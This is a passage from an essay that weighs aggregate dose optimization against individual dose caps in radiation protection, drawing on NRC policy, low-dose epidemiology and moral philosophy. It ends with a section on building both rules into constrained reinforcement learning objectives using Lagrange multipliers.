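Some specialists outside the NRC agree that ALARA went wrong. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) quotes Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, as saying that people drove doses as low as possible and "the 'reasonable' part got lost". The NRC points out that American plants differ widely in what they will pay to avoid dose and generally pay far more than its own figure of $5,200 per person-rem.

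That spending is weaker evidence of excess than it looks, because in the 1990s some of it paid for a margin below the dose limit, which plants would have reason to keep paying for without ALARA.

The projected savings are also small. The NRC expects the rule to save the industry $9.53 million a year, which the Environmental Protection Network calculates is about $560 for each of more than 17,000 licensees. Nieh told reporters that he expects no major changes at existing large reactors, but that companies designing new, smaller ones could move faster if they knew what the rules required. The benefit to them could be larger than the estimate, which leaves out effects the NRC could not quantify. But the NRC has not shown how much time or money ALARA adds to designing a new reactor.

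Even if it had, there would be a less drastic remedy. The Environmental Protection Network suggests keeping ALARA and writing explicit stopping rules into guidance. For example, the NRC could promise never to require a measure that costs more than $5,200 per person-rem. Designers would then have a clear limit and would still have to take cheaper measures. The NRC rejected mere clarification on the grounds that the word "reasonable" would go on causing disputes, but that objection is weaker against a rule that sets a dollar limit.

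### How far could doses rise?

No official figure exists for how much doses would increase. In its draft regulatory analysis, as quoted by the Environmental Protection Network, the NRC lists higher permitted exposure of workers and the public among the rule's benefits. It describes the possible health effects as "of unknown magnitude" but expects them to be minimal. The group replies that extra exposure is a cost, and that an agency that accepts LNT could calculate it.

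The limits alone would allow a very large increase. In 2018, boiling-water reactors averaged 945 workers per reactor, with an average dose of 1.2 mSv each. At that level, LNT implies about one expected cancer death for every 18 years a reactor operates. If all 945 workers received the full 50 mSv each year, it would imply more than two expected deaths per year, about 40 times as many.

Nobody expects that. Existing plants may keep their present programs, and they have other reasons to avoid dose, such as shortening outages and not having to manage people close to the limit. According to McDermott, the NRC is counting on its remaining rules and industry practice to keep doses low. The risk is greater where those other reasons are weak, as with doses to a plant's neighbors. Neighbors don't work the plant's outages, and their doses are already far below their limit, so the plant saves nothing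 by lowering them.

Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer at Kansas State University, told Pappas that public exposure is now well below 0.25 mSv a year and that he isn't sure it would stay there without regulatory pressure. The current objective for wastewater from nuclear plants is 0.03 mSv a year or less, while the new rule would require action only at 0.25 mSv.

### The evidence on low doses

All these estimates of deaths depend on LNT. The case against LNT rests on the lack of clear evidence of harm at low doses. Idaho National Laboratory's *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards* (2025) reviews the effects of doses up to 100 mSv a year and concludes that current protection may be overly conservative. According to the review, epidemiological studies have consistently failed to show statistically significant harm below that level at low dose rates, and studies of people who live with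 high natural background radiation have not found conclusive evidence of extra cancers.

Cells repair damaged DNA and may adapt to small doses, which is another reason to doubt that risk can be extrapolated in a straight line from high doses to low ones. The NRC accepts that both effects complicate the extrapolation.

A failure to find harm means little, though, if the study was too small to find it. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers (cancers other than those of the blood). Under LNT, a dose of 10 mSv raises a person's risk of fatal cancer by 0.05 percentage points. A study would need about 10 million exposed people and 10 million unexposed but otherwise alike to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance. At 100 mSv, it would need 100,000 in each group, because a difference ten times as large takes only a hundredth as many people to detect.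 Differences in smoking or diet between the groups could easily hide an effect of either size.

Large studies of workers can get closer to an answer, because employers recorded doses for decades. The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) followed about 310,000 workers in France, Britain and the United States, 28,089 of whom had died of solid cancers. Its 2023 results showed that the death rate from these cancers rose by 52% per gray of accumulated dose, with a 90% confidence interval of 27% to 77%. (The gray is the unit of absorbed dose. For gamma rays, one gray to the whole body is about one sievert.) For accumulated doses below 100 milligrays, the increase per gray was about twice as large, though less certain.

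A 52% rise per gray means roughly one extra death for every 100 workers with a career dose of 100 mSv. The ICRP's estimate of 5% per sievert implies one for every 200. According to Medical Xpress (2023), the researchers concluded that estimates from atomic bomb survivors, who received their doses all at once, may understate the risk of small doses over time.

INWORKS isn't conclusive. The researchers had no direct smoking data for most workers, although excluding lung cancer changed the result only modestly. A slope fitted to accumulated doses of tens of millisieverts also can't prove that one millisievert does harm. But the workers received their doses gradually, over whole careers, so the result is hard to reconcile with a claim that studies at low dose rates consistently find no harm.

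David Richardson, the epidemiologist at the University of California, Irvine, who led the study, told Pappas that receiving 50 mSv, the American annual limit for workers, every year of a career would add 20 percentage points to a worker's lifetime cancer risk. At the ICRP's figure of 5% per sievert, 40 such years would add about 10 points. For comparison, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration considers an exposure that kills one worker in 1,000 a significant risk.

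The NRC itself cites a 2020 analysis that found that a threshold for cancer, if there is one, would be no higher than 10 mSv. The Environmental Protection Network adds that Americans already receive an average of 6.2 mSv a year from natural and medical sources. If the threshold applied to a person's total annual dose and were below 6.2 mSv, these sources would already put most people above it, and any dose from a nuclear plant would still add risk.

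### What a threshold would change

Suppose, all the same, that a threshold $T$ exists, and that harm rises in proportion to dose above it. The expected harm to a group is then

$$k\sum_i \max(0,\; d_i - T),$$

where $d_i$ is each person's total dose and $k$ is the slope. A cap at $T$ would prevent all the harm and leave nothing to optimize below it, so a threshold weakens the case for optimization but strengthens the case for a cap.

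Spreading dose would then save lives. One worker who repairs the pump alone receives 62 mSv, of which 52 mSv does harm if the threshold is 10 mSv. Eight workers sharing the repair would receive 9.5 mSv each and come to no harm, although their collective dose is higher. Minimizing collective dose would therefore select the more harmful option, which a cap of 10 mSv would rule out.

Optimization could still reduce risk if the cap were well above the threshold. For example, if $T$ is 10 mSv and the limit is 50 mSv, workers who receive between 10 and 50 mSv run a risk that cheap shielding could reduce. By the NRC's account of the evidence, the American limit for workers is at least five times any plausible threshold. Even someone who rejects LNT would therefore need a lower limit, or a duty to reduce doses below the present one.

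Nobody knows whether there is a threshold, but a planner can include that uncertainty in the calculation. The value of avoiding a dose is proportional to its expected harm, so someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a given dose is harmless should pay $2,600 per person-rem to avoid it instead of $5,200. At the first site, where 100,000 people receive 0.2 mSv each, the filter costs $1 million a year and avoids a dose worth $5.2 million under LNT. Even a planner who is 80% sure that such doses are harmless should value the avoided dose at $1.04 million and buy the filter.

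## The moral case for using both, and the objections to it

Buying that filter would prevent about one cancer death every two years among 100,000 people, none of whom is in much danger. A dose limit aims instead to protect the one person who is in danger, even though this sometimes raises the total. *Ethics and radiation protection* (2007), by the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, treats the relationship between these aims as an old problem of moral philosophy. Hansson thinks philosophers' tools can help radiation protection, but also that philosophers can learn from the field how to find "pragmatic solutions to problems that may be intractable in principle". Pairing optimization with individual caps looks like such a solution, because a regulator can use both rules without first deciding whether the group or the individual matters more in general.

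### Why add harms together

The case for minimizing total risk starts from equality. If one person's cancer is as bad as another's, two cancers are worse than one, and a planner who can prevent either one or two at the same cost should prevent two. Otherwise the second person's life would make no difference to the decision.

Minimizing expected harm tends to minimize actual harm. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the example of a region that expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Chance variations largely cancel out over so many accidents, so compulsory belts will save about 100 people a year. This reasoning doesn't apply to a single rare event. Suppose a planner must accept either a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills 50 people or a 1-in-10 chance of one that kills one person. The first option has half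 the expected deaths (0.05 against 0.1), but nobody can know that it will turn out better. The reasoning applies again if the planner makes thousands of such choices by the same rule, as regulators of routine exposure do.

### What the sum leaves out

Hansson's main counterexample is a gas leak in a chemical factory. Only one repairman can fix it, and he would then have a 90% risk of dying in an explosion. The factory could instead vent the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbors a 1-in-1,000 risk of death. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and venting means 10, so a planner who minimizes expected deaths sends the repairman. Hansson claims that a rational person might refuse to do this because it is unfair to the repairman and infringes his rights, but does not claim that sending him would be wrong.

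A sum of harms and benefits doesn't show who bears the harm. Someone who has a painful operation to avoid a worse illness also gets the benefit, but the repairman is harmed for the neighbors' sake and gets none of what they gain, however large it is. The same happens less dramatically when a factory's profits spread across a country and its pollution stays in one town.

Hansson therefore begins with a presumption that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks what can override it. Requiring only a larger benefit to society is too weak, because it would let a planner send the repairman. Requiring a larger benefit to the exposed person is too strict. Strangers who drive in Stockholm endanger pedestrians without benefiting them, so under that rule any pedestrian could stop all traffic.

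Reciprocity solves part of the problem, since people who are allowed to drive can accept that others drive too. Hansson extends it to exchanges of different risks. For example, someone may live beside a factory whose product they never use, and someone who does use it may live beside the factory that makes what the first person buys. Exposing a person to a risk is then acceptable if the exposure is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. But a society could meet this condition while giving all its dangerous work to a lower class whose members end up only slightly better off than they would be outside society. The final criterion therefore also requires the system to be equitable, so that those at risk receive a fair share of its advantages.

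Hansson's criterion sets no numerical limit, but it gives some support to both individual risk caps and aggregate optimization. Almost no share of society's benefits could make a 90% risk of death worthwhile for the repairman, so almost any view of what those benefits are worth implies some cap on individual risk. The criterion also supports optimization, because a system that leaves cheap risk reductions undone works less to everyone's advantage than it could. But a plant could meet both its dose limit and its ALARA duties and still fail the criterion if the people it exposes get nothing from the arrangement.

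### Rights against risk

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked whether people who have a right not to be killed also have a right not to be put at a small risk of being killed. If every such risk violates their rights, nobody may drive. A theory of rights could instead prohibit only risks above some probability, but it would need a reason for choosing that probability. Nozick pointed out that a tradition in which stealing a penny violates someone's rights has no minimum size for harms, so it has no obvious basis for a minimum probability. Hansson concludes that any such threshold has to come from outside the theory of rights.

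Others doubt that a risk can violate a right. According to Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* (2012), the legal philosopher Stephen Perry argues that risk by itself is not a harm. If a toxin makes 25% of workers ill, each worker either has the bodily traits that lead to illness or lacks them, and "a 25% risk" mostly reflects our ignorance of which. Perry still thinks that imposing the risk can infringe a worker's rights, because people have an interest in the security of their health as well as in health itself. John Oberdiek agrees that it can, but his reason is that imposing a risk leaves a person fewer safe options to choose from. David McCarthy defended a right against risk earlier, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997).

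Steigleder's own answer has two principles. Everyone has a right not to be exposed to a risk of relevant harm without sufficient reasons, and everyone has a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. A general ban on some kinds of risk would restrict people's freedom too much, so people may impose those risks without a special justification each time. Other kinds do need one each time, because a general permission would damage people's well-being too much.

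The phrase "without sufficient reasons" leads to something very like ALARA. If a plant's operator could cheaply spare a worker 5 mSv but doesn't, the operator has no sufficient reason for imposing that dose, even if the worker is far below the limit. Someone who believes in rights can therefore demand optimization below the cap without adding up different people's doses.

### People's chances and people's fates

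Under a third tradition, T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and people may object only on their own behalf. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) illustrates this with Bob, whose death would spare ten million people slight discomfort. Nobody may pool the ten million small complaints, and each one is far weaker than Bob's.

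Contractualists disagree about how to measure a person's complaint when the outcome is uncertain. Ex ante contractualists discount the complaint by how unlikely the harm is to happen to that person, judged before the outcome is known. Ex post contractualists consider who will actually suffer, so if someone will almost certainly die, that person has a full complaint even though nobody yet knows who it is.

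*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) examines Johann Frick's Mass Vaccination case, which distinguishes aggregate risk optimization from per-person risk caps. In this case, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | Effect | Expected deaths | Highest risk of death for any child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralyzed leg | 0 | None |
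| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and otherwise dies | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy, and 1,000 whose names are known die | 1,000 | Certain death |

Let full health count as 10, life with a paralyzed leg as 8 and death as 0. Vaccine 1 then gives each child 8, and vaccine 2 gives each child 9.99 on average. Someone who cared only about one child, Ann, would choose vaccine 2. The same is true for every other child, so Frick argues that choosing vaccine 2 is justifiable to each of them. Scanlon first took the ex post view, which favors vaccine 1, but later changed his position, crediting Frick. Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, also thinks contractualism is well suited to explaining why people may accept a risk of something that nobody could directly do to them, though it is hard to say what "directly" means.

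A planner who only adds up well-being gives vaccines 2 and 3 the same score. A cap of 1 in 1,000 on each child's risk allows vaccine 2 and forbids vaccine 3, just as the ex ante view does. In this sense a cap protects people's chances, but it can't protect everyone's life if the population is large. If 100,000 people each receive 1 mSv of radiation, the public limit, about five of them are likely to die of it, and the chance that nobody does is below 1%.

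An ex post contractualist would therefore object to many exposures that comply with the cap. Endörfer notes that this view could rule out air travel, because falling debris will eventually injure someone on the ground who never flies. The ex post complaint applies only where a harm is foreseeable, so both views can accept exposing a village of 200 people at the public limit, with 0.01 expected deaths, but they diverge as the number of people grows.

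The ex ante view also has a problem, because people's chances depend on what the planner knows. In Rüger's example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must let him either shoot the one in the weak box, who will die, or shoot at the other 25, whom the breaking glass will disfigure. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists of both kinds would save her. If the boxes are opaque and disfigurement is rated 9.5 on the same scale, each hostage can expect about 9.62 if you choose the killing and 9.52 if you choose the disfigurement, so on the ex ante view you should let someone die. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should matter. A cap of 1 in 1,000 on each person's risk of death would still rule out the killing, since each hostage's risk is 1 in 26, but it would allow the killing if there were more than a thousand boxes.

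Radiation protection faces a milder version of this problem, because people differ in how susceptible they are to cancer. Suppose 1% of workers had twenty times the average risk. At 20 mSv the average risk is 1 in 1,000, but theirs would be 1 in 50. An employer who couldn't identify them would seem to comply with a cap of 1 in 1,000, but a cheap test would show that their risk exceeded it. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by objective risk instead of by what the planner knows. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Oberdiek goes by what a reasonable person would know after taking proper care to find out. Oberdiek's standard is easier to apply, and it would require the employer to use the test.

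### Six deaths among billions

Sumner and Gilmour (1995), in *Radiation Protection and Moral Theory*, brought the problem of deaths below the cap to radiation protection. Their example is krypton-85, a radioactive gas that the British reprocessing plant at Sellafield released into the air. One year's discharge at the authorized limit would have given the world's population a collective dose of 123 man-sieverts. Divided among 4.5 billion people, that is 27 billionths of a sievert each, or a risk of fatal cancer of about 1 in 740 million, which implies about six fatal cancers in total.

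Sumner and Gilmour deny that the tiny individual risk makes the six deaths acceptable. They compare the discharge to a gunman who has vowed to kill one Londoner at random. Each Londoner's risk is one in several million, yet the police should obviously stop him. The comparison proves that a small risk to each person doesn't by itself excuse an act, but not that the discharge is as bad as six murders, because the gunman means to kill and the plant's operators don't.

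One of the officials' standard replies was that nobody will ever identify the victims. Sumner and Gilmour answer that we owe as much to unknown people as to known ones, and Hansson's work on undetectable effects supports them. Population studies can reliably detect only increases of about 10% or more in a disease. If a disease kills one person in ten, a hazard that kills another one in a hundred could therefore go unnoticed, even though that risk is far above most proposed limits of concern, which lie between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

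Another reply is to compare the deaths with a much larger number, but any death toll looks small if the number is large enough. A government minister, for example, compared about 25 British deaths a year from weapons fallout with 130,000 from all cancers.

A third reply is that radiation-induced cancer takes about 15 years of life on average, while a fatal accident takes 35. Sumner and Gilmour see no moral difference between kinds of death. That goes too far, since losing 35 years is worse than losing 15. But even after adjusting for years lost, six cancers are equivalent to about two and a half fatal accidents.

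Defenders of the industry also said that roads and mines kill people. Sumner and Gilmour respond that a person can choose not to drive or mine but can't avoid the discharged krypton. This reply works better for mining than for traffic, because a baby in a city breathes exhaust fumes without choosing to.

Sumner and Gilmour conclude that anyone who rejects utilitarianism must reject any discharge above zero, but Hansson and ex ante contractualists reject utilitarianism without requiring zero risk. Hansson's criterion raises a hard question about Sellafield, because most of the six victims would live abroad and gain nothing from the plant. The criterion would require them to benefit from a wider exchange of risks between countries. Such a benefit is more plausible for people in Denmark than for people in a poor country that gets little from other nations' industries.

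An ALARA calculation at least takes the six deaths into account. At the NRC's price of $520,000 per man-sievert, avoiding the whole collective dose would be worth about $64 million, so the plant should capture the gas if it can do so for less. None of the per-person caps in use would have prompted this comparison.

### Drawing lots

In the pump repair from earlier sections, either one worker receives 62 mSv or twenty receive 5 mSv each. Suppose the twenty draw lots and the loser does the whole job. Before the draw, each worker has a 1-in-20 chance of receiving 62 mSv, or an expected dose of 3.1 mSv. Sharing the work would give each worker a 1 in 4,000 risk of fatal cancer. The draw lowers that risk to about 1 in 6,500 and also lowers the collective dose. Frick's reasoning about Ann applies to each of them. If a cap existed only to improve people's chances at the outset, the plant should hold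 the draw.

Yet the draw makes a cap of 20 mSv ineffective. Hansson's gas leak example shows this more clearly. If a thousand qualified people drew lots to decide who enters the machine room, each would face a 0.9 in 1,000 risk of death before the draw, just inside HSE's upper bound for workers. The person chosen would then face a 90% risk. A large enough pool of people would bring any job within the bound.

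The cap should apply at the last moment when somebody can still change who bears the risk. After the draw, the manager knows who will receive 62 mSv and can still divide the work. The manager can tell that worker that everyone had the same chance, which explains why a colleague wasn't picked, but not why nineteen colleagues can't take 5 mSv each. Cancer is also a matter of luck, but once a worker has received a dose, nobody can identify the unlucky person and step in. A lottery can be a fair way to choose among workers for a job that already meets the cap, but it can't replace the cap.

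Learning who will be harmed doesn't always justify a change of plan, though. Rüger imagines two vaccines, each of which will fail a different thousand children, and nobody knows which children they are. If the doctors pick one vaccine and then learn whom it will fail, switching would only swap one group of victims for another. The pump repair is different because the manager has an option that gives nobody a large dose.

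### Objections to the pair

One objection is that the exact level of a cap is hard to justify, such as why a dose limit should be 20 mSv rather than 19 or 25. HSE had called it reasonable to draw the line for workers at a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000. Sumner and Gilmour asked to whom this seemed reasonable and on what grounds, and called such writing "the language of bogus expertise". The history of dose limits gives them some support. According to *Justification of dose limits* (2022), the ICRP's limits and the arguments for them have changed considerably over 90 years, largely because of new research but partly because perceptions of the ethical values changed.

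*The scientific nature of the linear no-threshold (LNT) model* responds that the limits were never based on science alone, since the ICRP also relies on ethical values and practical experience. Setting them therefore involves a good deal of judgment. But speed limits are slightly arbitrary too, and drivers are still safer with them than without them. Optimization also makes the exact dose limit matter less, because operators still have to look for ways to reduce doses that fall just below it.

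A philosopher may object that using both methods combines two contradictory moral theories. *Ethical Problems in Radiation Protection* (Shrader-Frechette and Persson, 2001) describes utilitarians who defend trading individual exposure for social benefit, and egalitarians who think such trades violate people's rights unless the losers receive compensation. If we may offset one person's harm against another's, it seems irrational to stop at a cap, and if we may not, it seems wrong to optimize a sum even below the cap.

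The two rules themselves don't conflict, however, because "choose the lowest total among the options within the cap" has a clear answer whenever at least one option meets the cap. People can also accept both rules for different reasons. A utilitarian may want caps because operators underestimate harm when it suits them, and someone who believes in rights can use Steigleder's principle to justify reducing doses below the limit. *Ethical foundations of the system of radiological protection* (Cho, Cantone and colleagues, 2018) lists beneficence, prudence, justice and dignity as values the ICRP itself appeals to, and traces individual dose restrictions to justice, since these restrictions keep anyone from carrying an unfair burden of risk.

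This agreement ends when somebody has to choose the numbers. A utilitarian will want to loosen a cap that increases deaths, and a contractualist may see little reason to add up doses of billionths of a sievert. Using both rules lets them work together on most decisions, but it doesn't settle what to do about krypton.

Caps can lead to more deaths, as the two-route example showed. Sharing the pump repair among twenty workers causes about one extra death for every 530 repairs. The best defense is that these extra deaths come from risks small enough for each person to accept, while the lone worker would carry a much larger risk for everyone else's benefit. Public health has the same conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk, which the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose called the prevention paradox. John (2014) finds in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*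 that ex ante contractualism matches most people's intuitions in many of these cases but perhaps can't match all of them. The defense weakens as the number of extra deaths grows.

The opposite objection is that a cap permits too much harm, because operators will treat any risk below it as allowed. This objection succeeds against a cap used alone, since any number of people could be exposed to risks just below it. Adding optimization answers most of the objection, because operators must then justify every avoidable dose. Some deaths remain even after the best optimization. For these cases, Hansson adds that a good enough reason overrides a person's right against risk but doesn't cancel it. An operator with permission to discharge still has obligations to the people at risk, such as continuing to look for a cleaner method.

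### When the total is very large

In Hansson's gas leak example, sparing the repairman results in 9.1 more expected deaths than sending him. If the factory stood in a city and ten million people faced the same 1-in-1,000 risk, sparing him would result in about 10,000 more. Few people would still refuse to send him.

Rights theorists mostly leave room for this. Steigleder holds that most rights are not absolute and that one person's more important right can take priority over another's less important one, but also that nobody may sacrifice one person for others, however many they are. Alan Gewirth defined an absolute right more narrowly, as an innocent person's right not to become the intended victim of a homicidal project. Sending the repairman is not such a project, because the plan would work just as well if he survived. Venting the gas isn't clearly permissible either, because a 1-in-1,000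 risk is ten times HSE's bound for the public. Since both options break a cap, the total risk has to play some part in the choice.

A cap that gave way whenever breaking it would save more than some fixed number of lives would work much like a steep distribution weight. It would also give every operator with an expensive problem a reason to claim that the number had been reached. Radiation protection instead has separate rules for emergencies. Reference levels replace the ordinary limits, and Publication 103 sets no dose restriction for informed volunteers who are saving lives, as long as the benefit to others outweighs their own risk. The repairman could volunteer under that rule, but a manager could not rely on it to order him in.

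### Consent and compensation

The rule for volunteers works because a rescuer can say no. Hansson points out that we can't require everyone's permission for ordinary risks, because each of us could then veto our neighbors' cars and heating. Imagining a fair bargain doesn't settle the matter either, because cautious people and gamblers would agree to different rules. The positions in this debate therefore give consent and compensation different roles.

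| Position | Consent | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize total risk | Matters only if it affects how much harm or benefit results | Worth paying if it does more good than it costs |
| Hansson | No veto over each separate risk | A fair share of the benefits of the whole system |
| Egalitarians, as Shrader-Frechette and Persson describe them | Necessary, unless those who impose the risk pay for it | Due even for small risks, though no sum makes good a death |
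| Ex ante contractualism | Each person could accept their own chances | By Endörfer's account, only in proportion to the chance of harm |
| Ex post contractualism | The eventual victim could not reasonably object | Due to the people actually harmed, for the harm they suffer |

A utilitarian view of compensation can lead to not telling victims that they were put at risk. Shrader-Frechette and Persson cite the US Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which weighed costs against benefits and argued against notifying victims of past experiments if their lifetime risk was below 1 in 1,000.

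Ex ante and ex post contractualists could spend the same money on different people. In a case that Endörfer takes from the philosopher Rahul Kumar, ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of serious injury from debris. One of them, a farmer called Jeb, loses an arm. If fair compensation for an arm is $1 million, airlines could pay everyone $1 in advance or pay about ten victims $1 million each. Endörfer thinks it callous to tell Jeb that a dollar is all he is owed, and argues that the ex ante view can't explain why Jeb should get more. Kumar defends the ex ante view but also wants victims to have a claim to compensation, which the ex post view explains more easily. Endörfer argues that the ex post view also forbids less than its critics suppose, because activities can become acceptable when their victims are compensated.

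This remedy is hard to deliver for radiation, because doctors usually can't tell what caused a particular cancer. A dose of 10 mSv adds 0.05 percentage points to a 20% risk of dying of cancer, so among people who each received that dose, it caused roughly one in 400 of the cancer deaths. A fund that paid every family in full would make about 400 payments for each death the radiation caused. If it split one full payment among the 400 families, the victim's family would get only $2,500 for every $1 million it was owed. Sumner and Gilmour contrast this with mesothelioma, a cancer that they say only asbestos causes, so its victims can claim compensation as injured workers. They expected doctors to learn to recognize radiation-induced cancers too, which would let a fund pay the right people.

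People harmed centuries from now by today's nuclear waste can neither consent nor sue. Shrader-Frechette and Persson report that some scientists propose a trust fund for them, while other experts think it is impossible to compensate people so far in the future. If it is impossible, a planner has more reason to prevent the radiation dose.

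## Writing both rules into an AI objective

Regulators can leave the word "reasonable" to the judgment of plant managers, but an AI system needs both rules in a form it can compute. Let $\pi$ be the system's policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation, and let $R_i(\pi)$ be the risk that this policy imposes on person $i$. With a cap of $c$, the problem is to choose $\pi$ so that

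$$\sum_i R_i(\pi) \text{ is as small as possible, with } R_i(\pi) \le c \text{ for every person } i.$$

Minimizing risk alone makes sense only if the amount of activity is fixed, as in the two-route example. A dispatcher that could also cancel deliveries would cancel them all, because making no deliveries creates no risk. Its objective should be benefit minus harm, $V(\pi) - w\sum_i R_i(\pi)$, within the same caps, where $V$ is the value of the deliveries and $w$ is the delivery value treated as equal to one expected death. Somebody has to choose $w$, just as a planner has to choose α for a shield.

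### Turning a cap into a price

The usual way to handle such caps is the method of Lagrange multipliers, which turns each cap into a price. Every person gets a multiplier $\lambda_i$ of zero or more, and the system minimizes

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\sum_i R_i(\pi)+\sum_i \lambda_i\,(R_i(\pi)-c)=\sum_i(1+\lambda_i)\,R_i(\pi)-c\sum_i\lambda_i.$$

In the second form, the risk to person $i$ counts $1+\lambda_i$ times. While that risk is above the cap, the multiplier $\lambda_i$ rises, and policies that endanger the person score worse and worse. Once the risk is below the cap, the multiplier falls toward zero. At the solution, only people whose risk is exactly at the cap have a positive multiplier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation". It works like a distribution weight, except that its size is calculated during optimization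 instead of chosen beforehand.

In the two-route example, with a cap of 10 in a million, the correct multiplier for each resident of Route A is 0.5. Their risk then counts one and a half times, which raises the weighted total for sending every trip along A from 0.004 to 0.006, the same as for Route B. Every split now has the same weighted total, so the weights alone don't determine the right one. The dispatcher would send everything along A if the multiplier were slightly lower, and everything along B if it were slightly higher. The cap determines the split of one quarter, because the risk to each resident of A has to equal the cap exactly.

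The multipliers also give the shadow price of the cap, which is how much total risk would fall if the cap were one unit looser. With a cap of $c$ in a million, the share of trips on A is $c/40$ and the expected number of deaths is $0.006 - 0.00005c$ a year. Loosening the cap by one in a million reduces expected deaths by 0.00005 a year, or one death in 20,000 years. The multipliers give the same figure, since 100 residents times 0.5 times one in a million is 0.00005. Above 40 in a million the cap has no effect, so its shadow price is zero.

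A town council could use this number to decide whether 10 is the right cap. Tightening it to 9 would reduce expected deaths by 0.0001 a year among the residents of A and increase them by 0.00015 among the residents of B. The council would have to decide whether reducing the risk to the people at greatest risk is worth a net increase of 0.00005 expected deaths a year.

### Learning the prices during training

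A problem with two routes can be solved on paper, but many AI systems learn their policies by reinforcement learning. They try out actions, usually in simulation, and shift toward those that earn more reward. In constrained reinforcement learning, actions also have costs, and each kind of cost has a limit. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem with one multiplier for each limit. If each person's risk is a separate cost, training goes as follows.

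1. Set the cap, start with any policy, and give everyone a multiplier of zero.
2. Run the policy many times in simulation and estimate the benefit and each person's risk.
3. Adjust the policy slightly to improve the benefit minus the weighted risk, counting person $i$'s risk $1+\lambda_i$ times.
4. Update each multiplier to $\max(0,\ \lambda_i + \eta\,(R_i - c))$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
5. Go back to step 2, and continue until the policy and the multipliers settle. The multipliers should change more slowly than the policy.
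6. Test the finished policy on new cases and compare each person's risk with the cap.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that, in theory, the procedure converges to the optimal policy in the limit of infinite data, because these problems have no "duality gap". This means that the best result with the right penalty weights is as good as the best result under the original limits. The sixth step is an addition to the standard procedure, and the dispatcher example shows why it is necessary.

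Suppose the dispatcher finds the best policy for the current multiplier in every round, and the multiplier changes by 0.02 for each one-in-a-million of risk above or below the cap.

| Round | Multiplier for residents of A | Route for all trips | Risk to each resident of A | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 40 in a million | +0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | B | None | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | A | 40 in a million | +0.6 |
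| 4 | 1.0 | B | None | −0.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | B | None | −0.2 |
| 6 | 0.6 | B | None | −0.2 |
| 7 | 0.4 | A | 40 in a million | +0.6 |

From round 3 on, training repeats a cycle of four rounds, with every trip going along A in one round and along B in the other three. On average a quarter of the trips go along A, which is the correct share, but no single round has that split. An engineer who stopped training after round 7 and deployed the latest policy would expose the residents of A to four times the cap.

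This happens because the multiplier adds up past violations, so it stays high after a violation has ended. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses a remedy from control engineering, making the multiplier also respond to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this remedy depends heavily on its settings. Its own version estimates and cancels outside disturbances and gradually tightens the limit from the policy's initial cost, which reduced the rate of violations by up to 74% on standard tests.

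Another remedy is to add a penalty proportional to the square of the gap between a person's risk and the cap. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a penalty, and it works very well for the dispatcher. If the penalty for each resident of A is 0.025 times the squared gap (in millionths), the dispatcher first sends half of the trips along A. The multiplier then moves to 0.5, and the dispatcher sends exactly a quarter in the second round and every round after that. The proof that the method converges assumes that the problem is convex, which roughly means that any solution that small changes can't improve is the best one overall. The dispatcher's problem is convex, but training a neural network usually isn't.

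### Trained policies often miss the limit

Spoor and colleagues did 2,480 training runs on eight simulated tasks. In four, a robot moves around hazards, and in the other four, it runs as fast as it can under a speed limit. They compared a fixed multiplier, chosen after trying 25 values, with the standard update and with Stooke and colleagues' version. No method was consistently best, and the ranking changed with the limit even within one task.

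In a task where the robot had to reach a goal, Stooke and colleagues' update gave an average cost of 27.5 against a limit of 10. At a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded it on average. Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting of Stooke and colleagues' update, so tuning might have improved its results. An average below the limit also does not mean every run stayed below it. On one of the running tasks, the fixed multiplier gave an average cost of 284 against a limit of 400, but the standard deviation between runs was 428, so some runs must have been far over the limit.

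The multiplier's starting value also matters. In *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026), a study of automated vehicles, raising this value from 4 to 6 made a standard method less accurate at following its path without making it much safer. The study is weak evidence by itself because it used a single random seed for training and promoted a rival method, but its result agrees with the larger comparison.

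These tests had one limit each. A dispatcher for a whole city would need one for every resident, or at least for every street, and more limits mean more chances to violate one. If a designer can calculate the risks beforehand, as with the two routes, an ordinary optimization program can find the exact answer, so the system doesn't need to learn it. A system that does have to learn needs a separate check after training to confirm that it stays within the caps, because a multiplier only penalizes violations during training.

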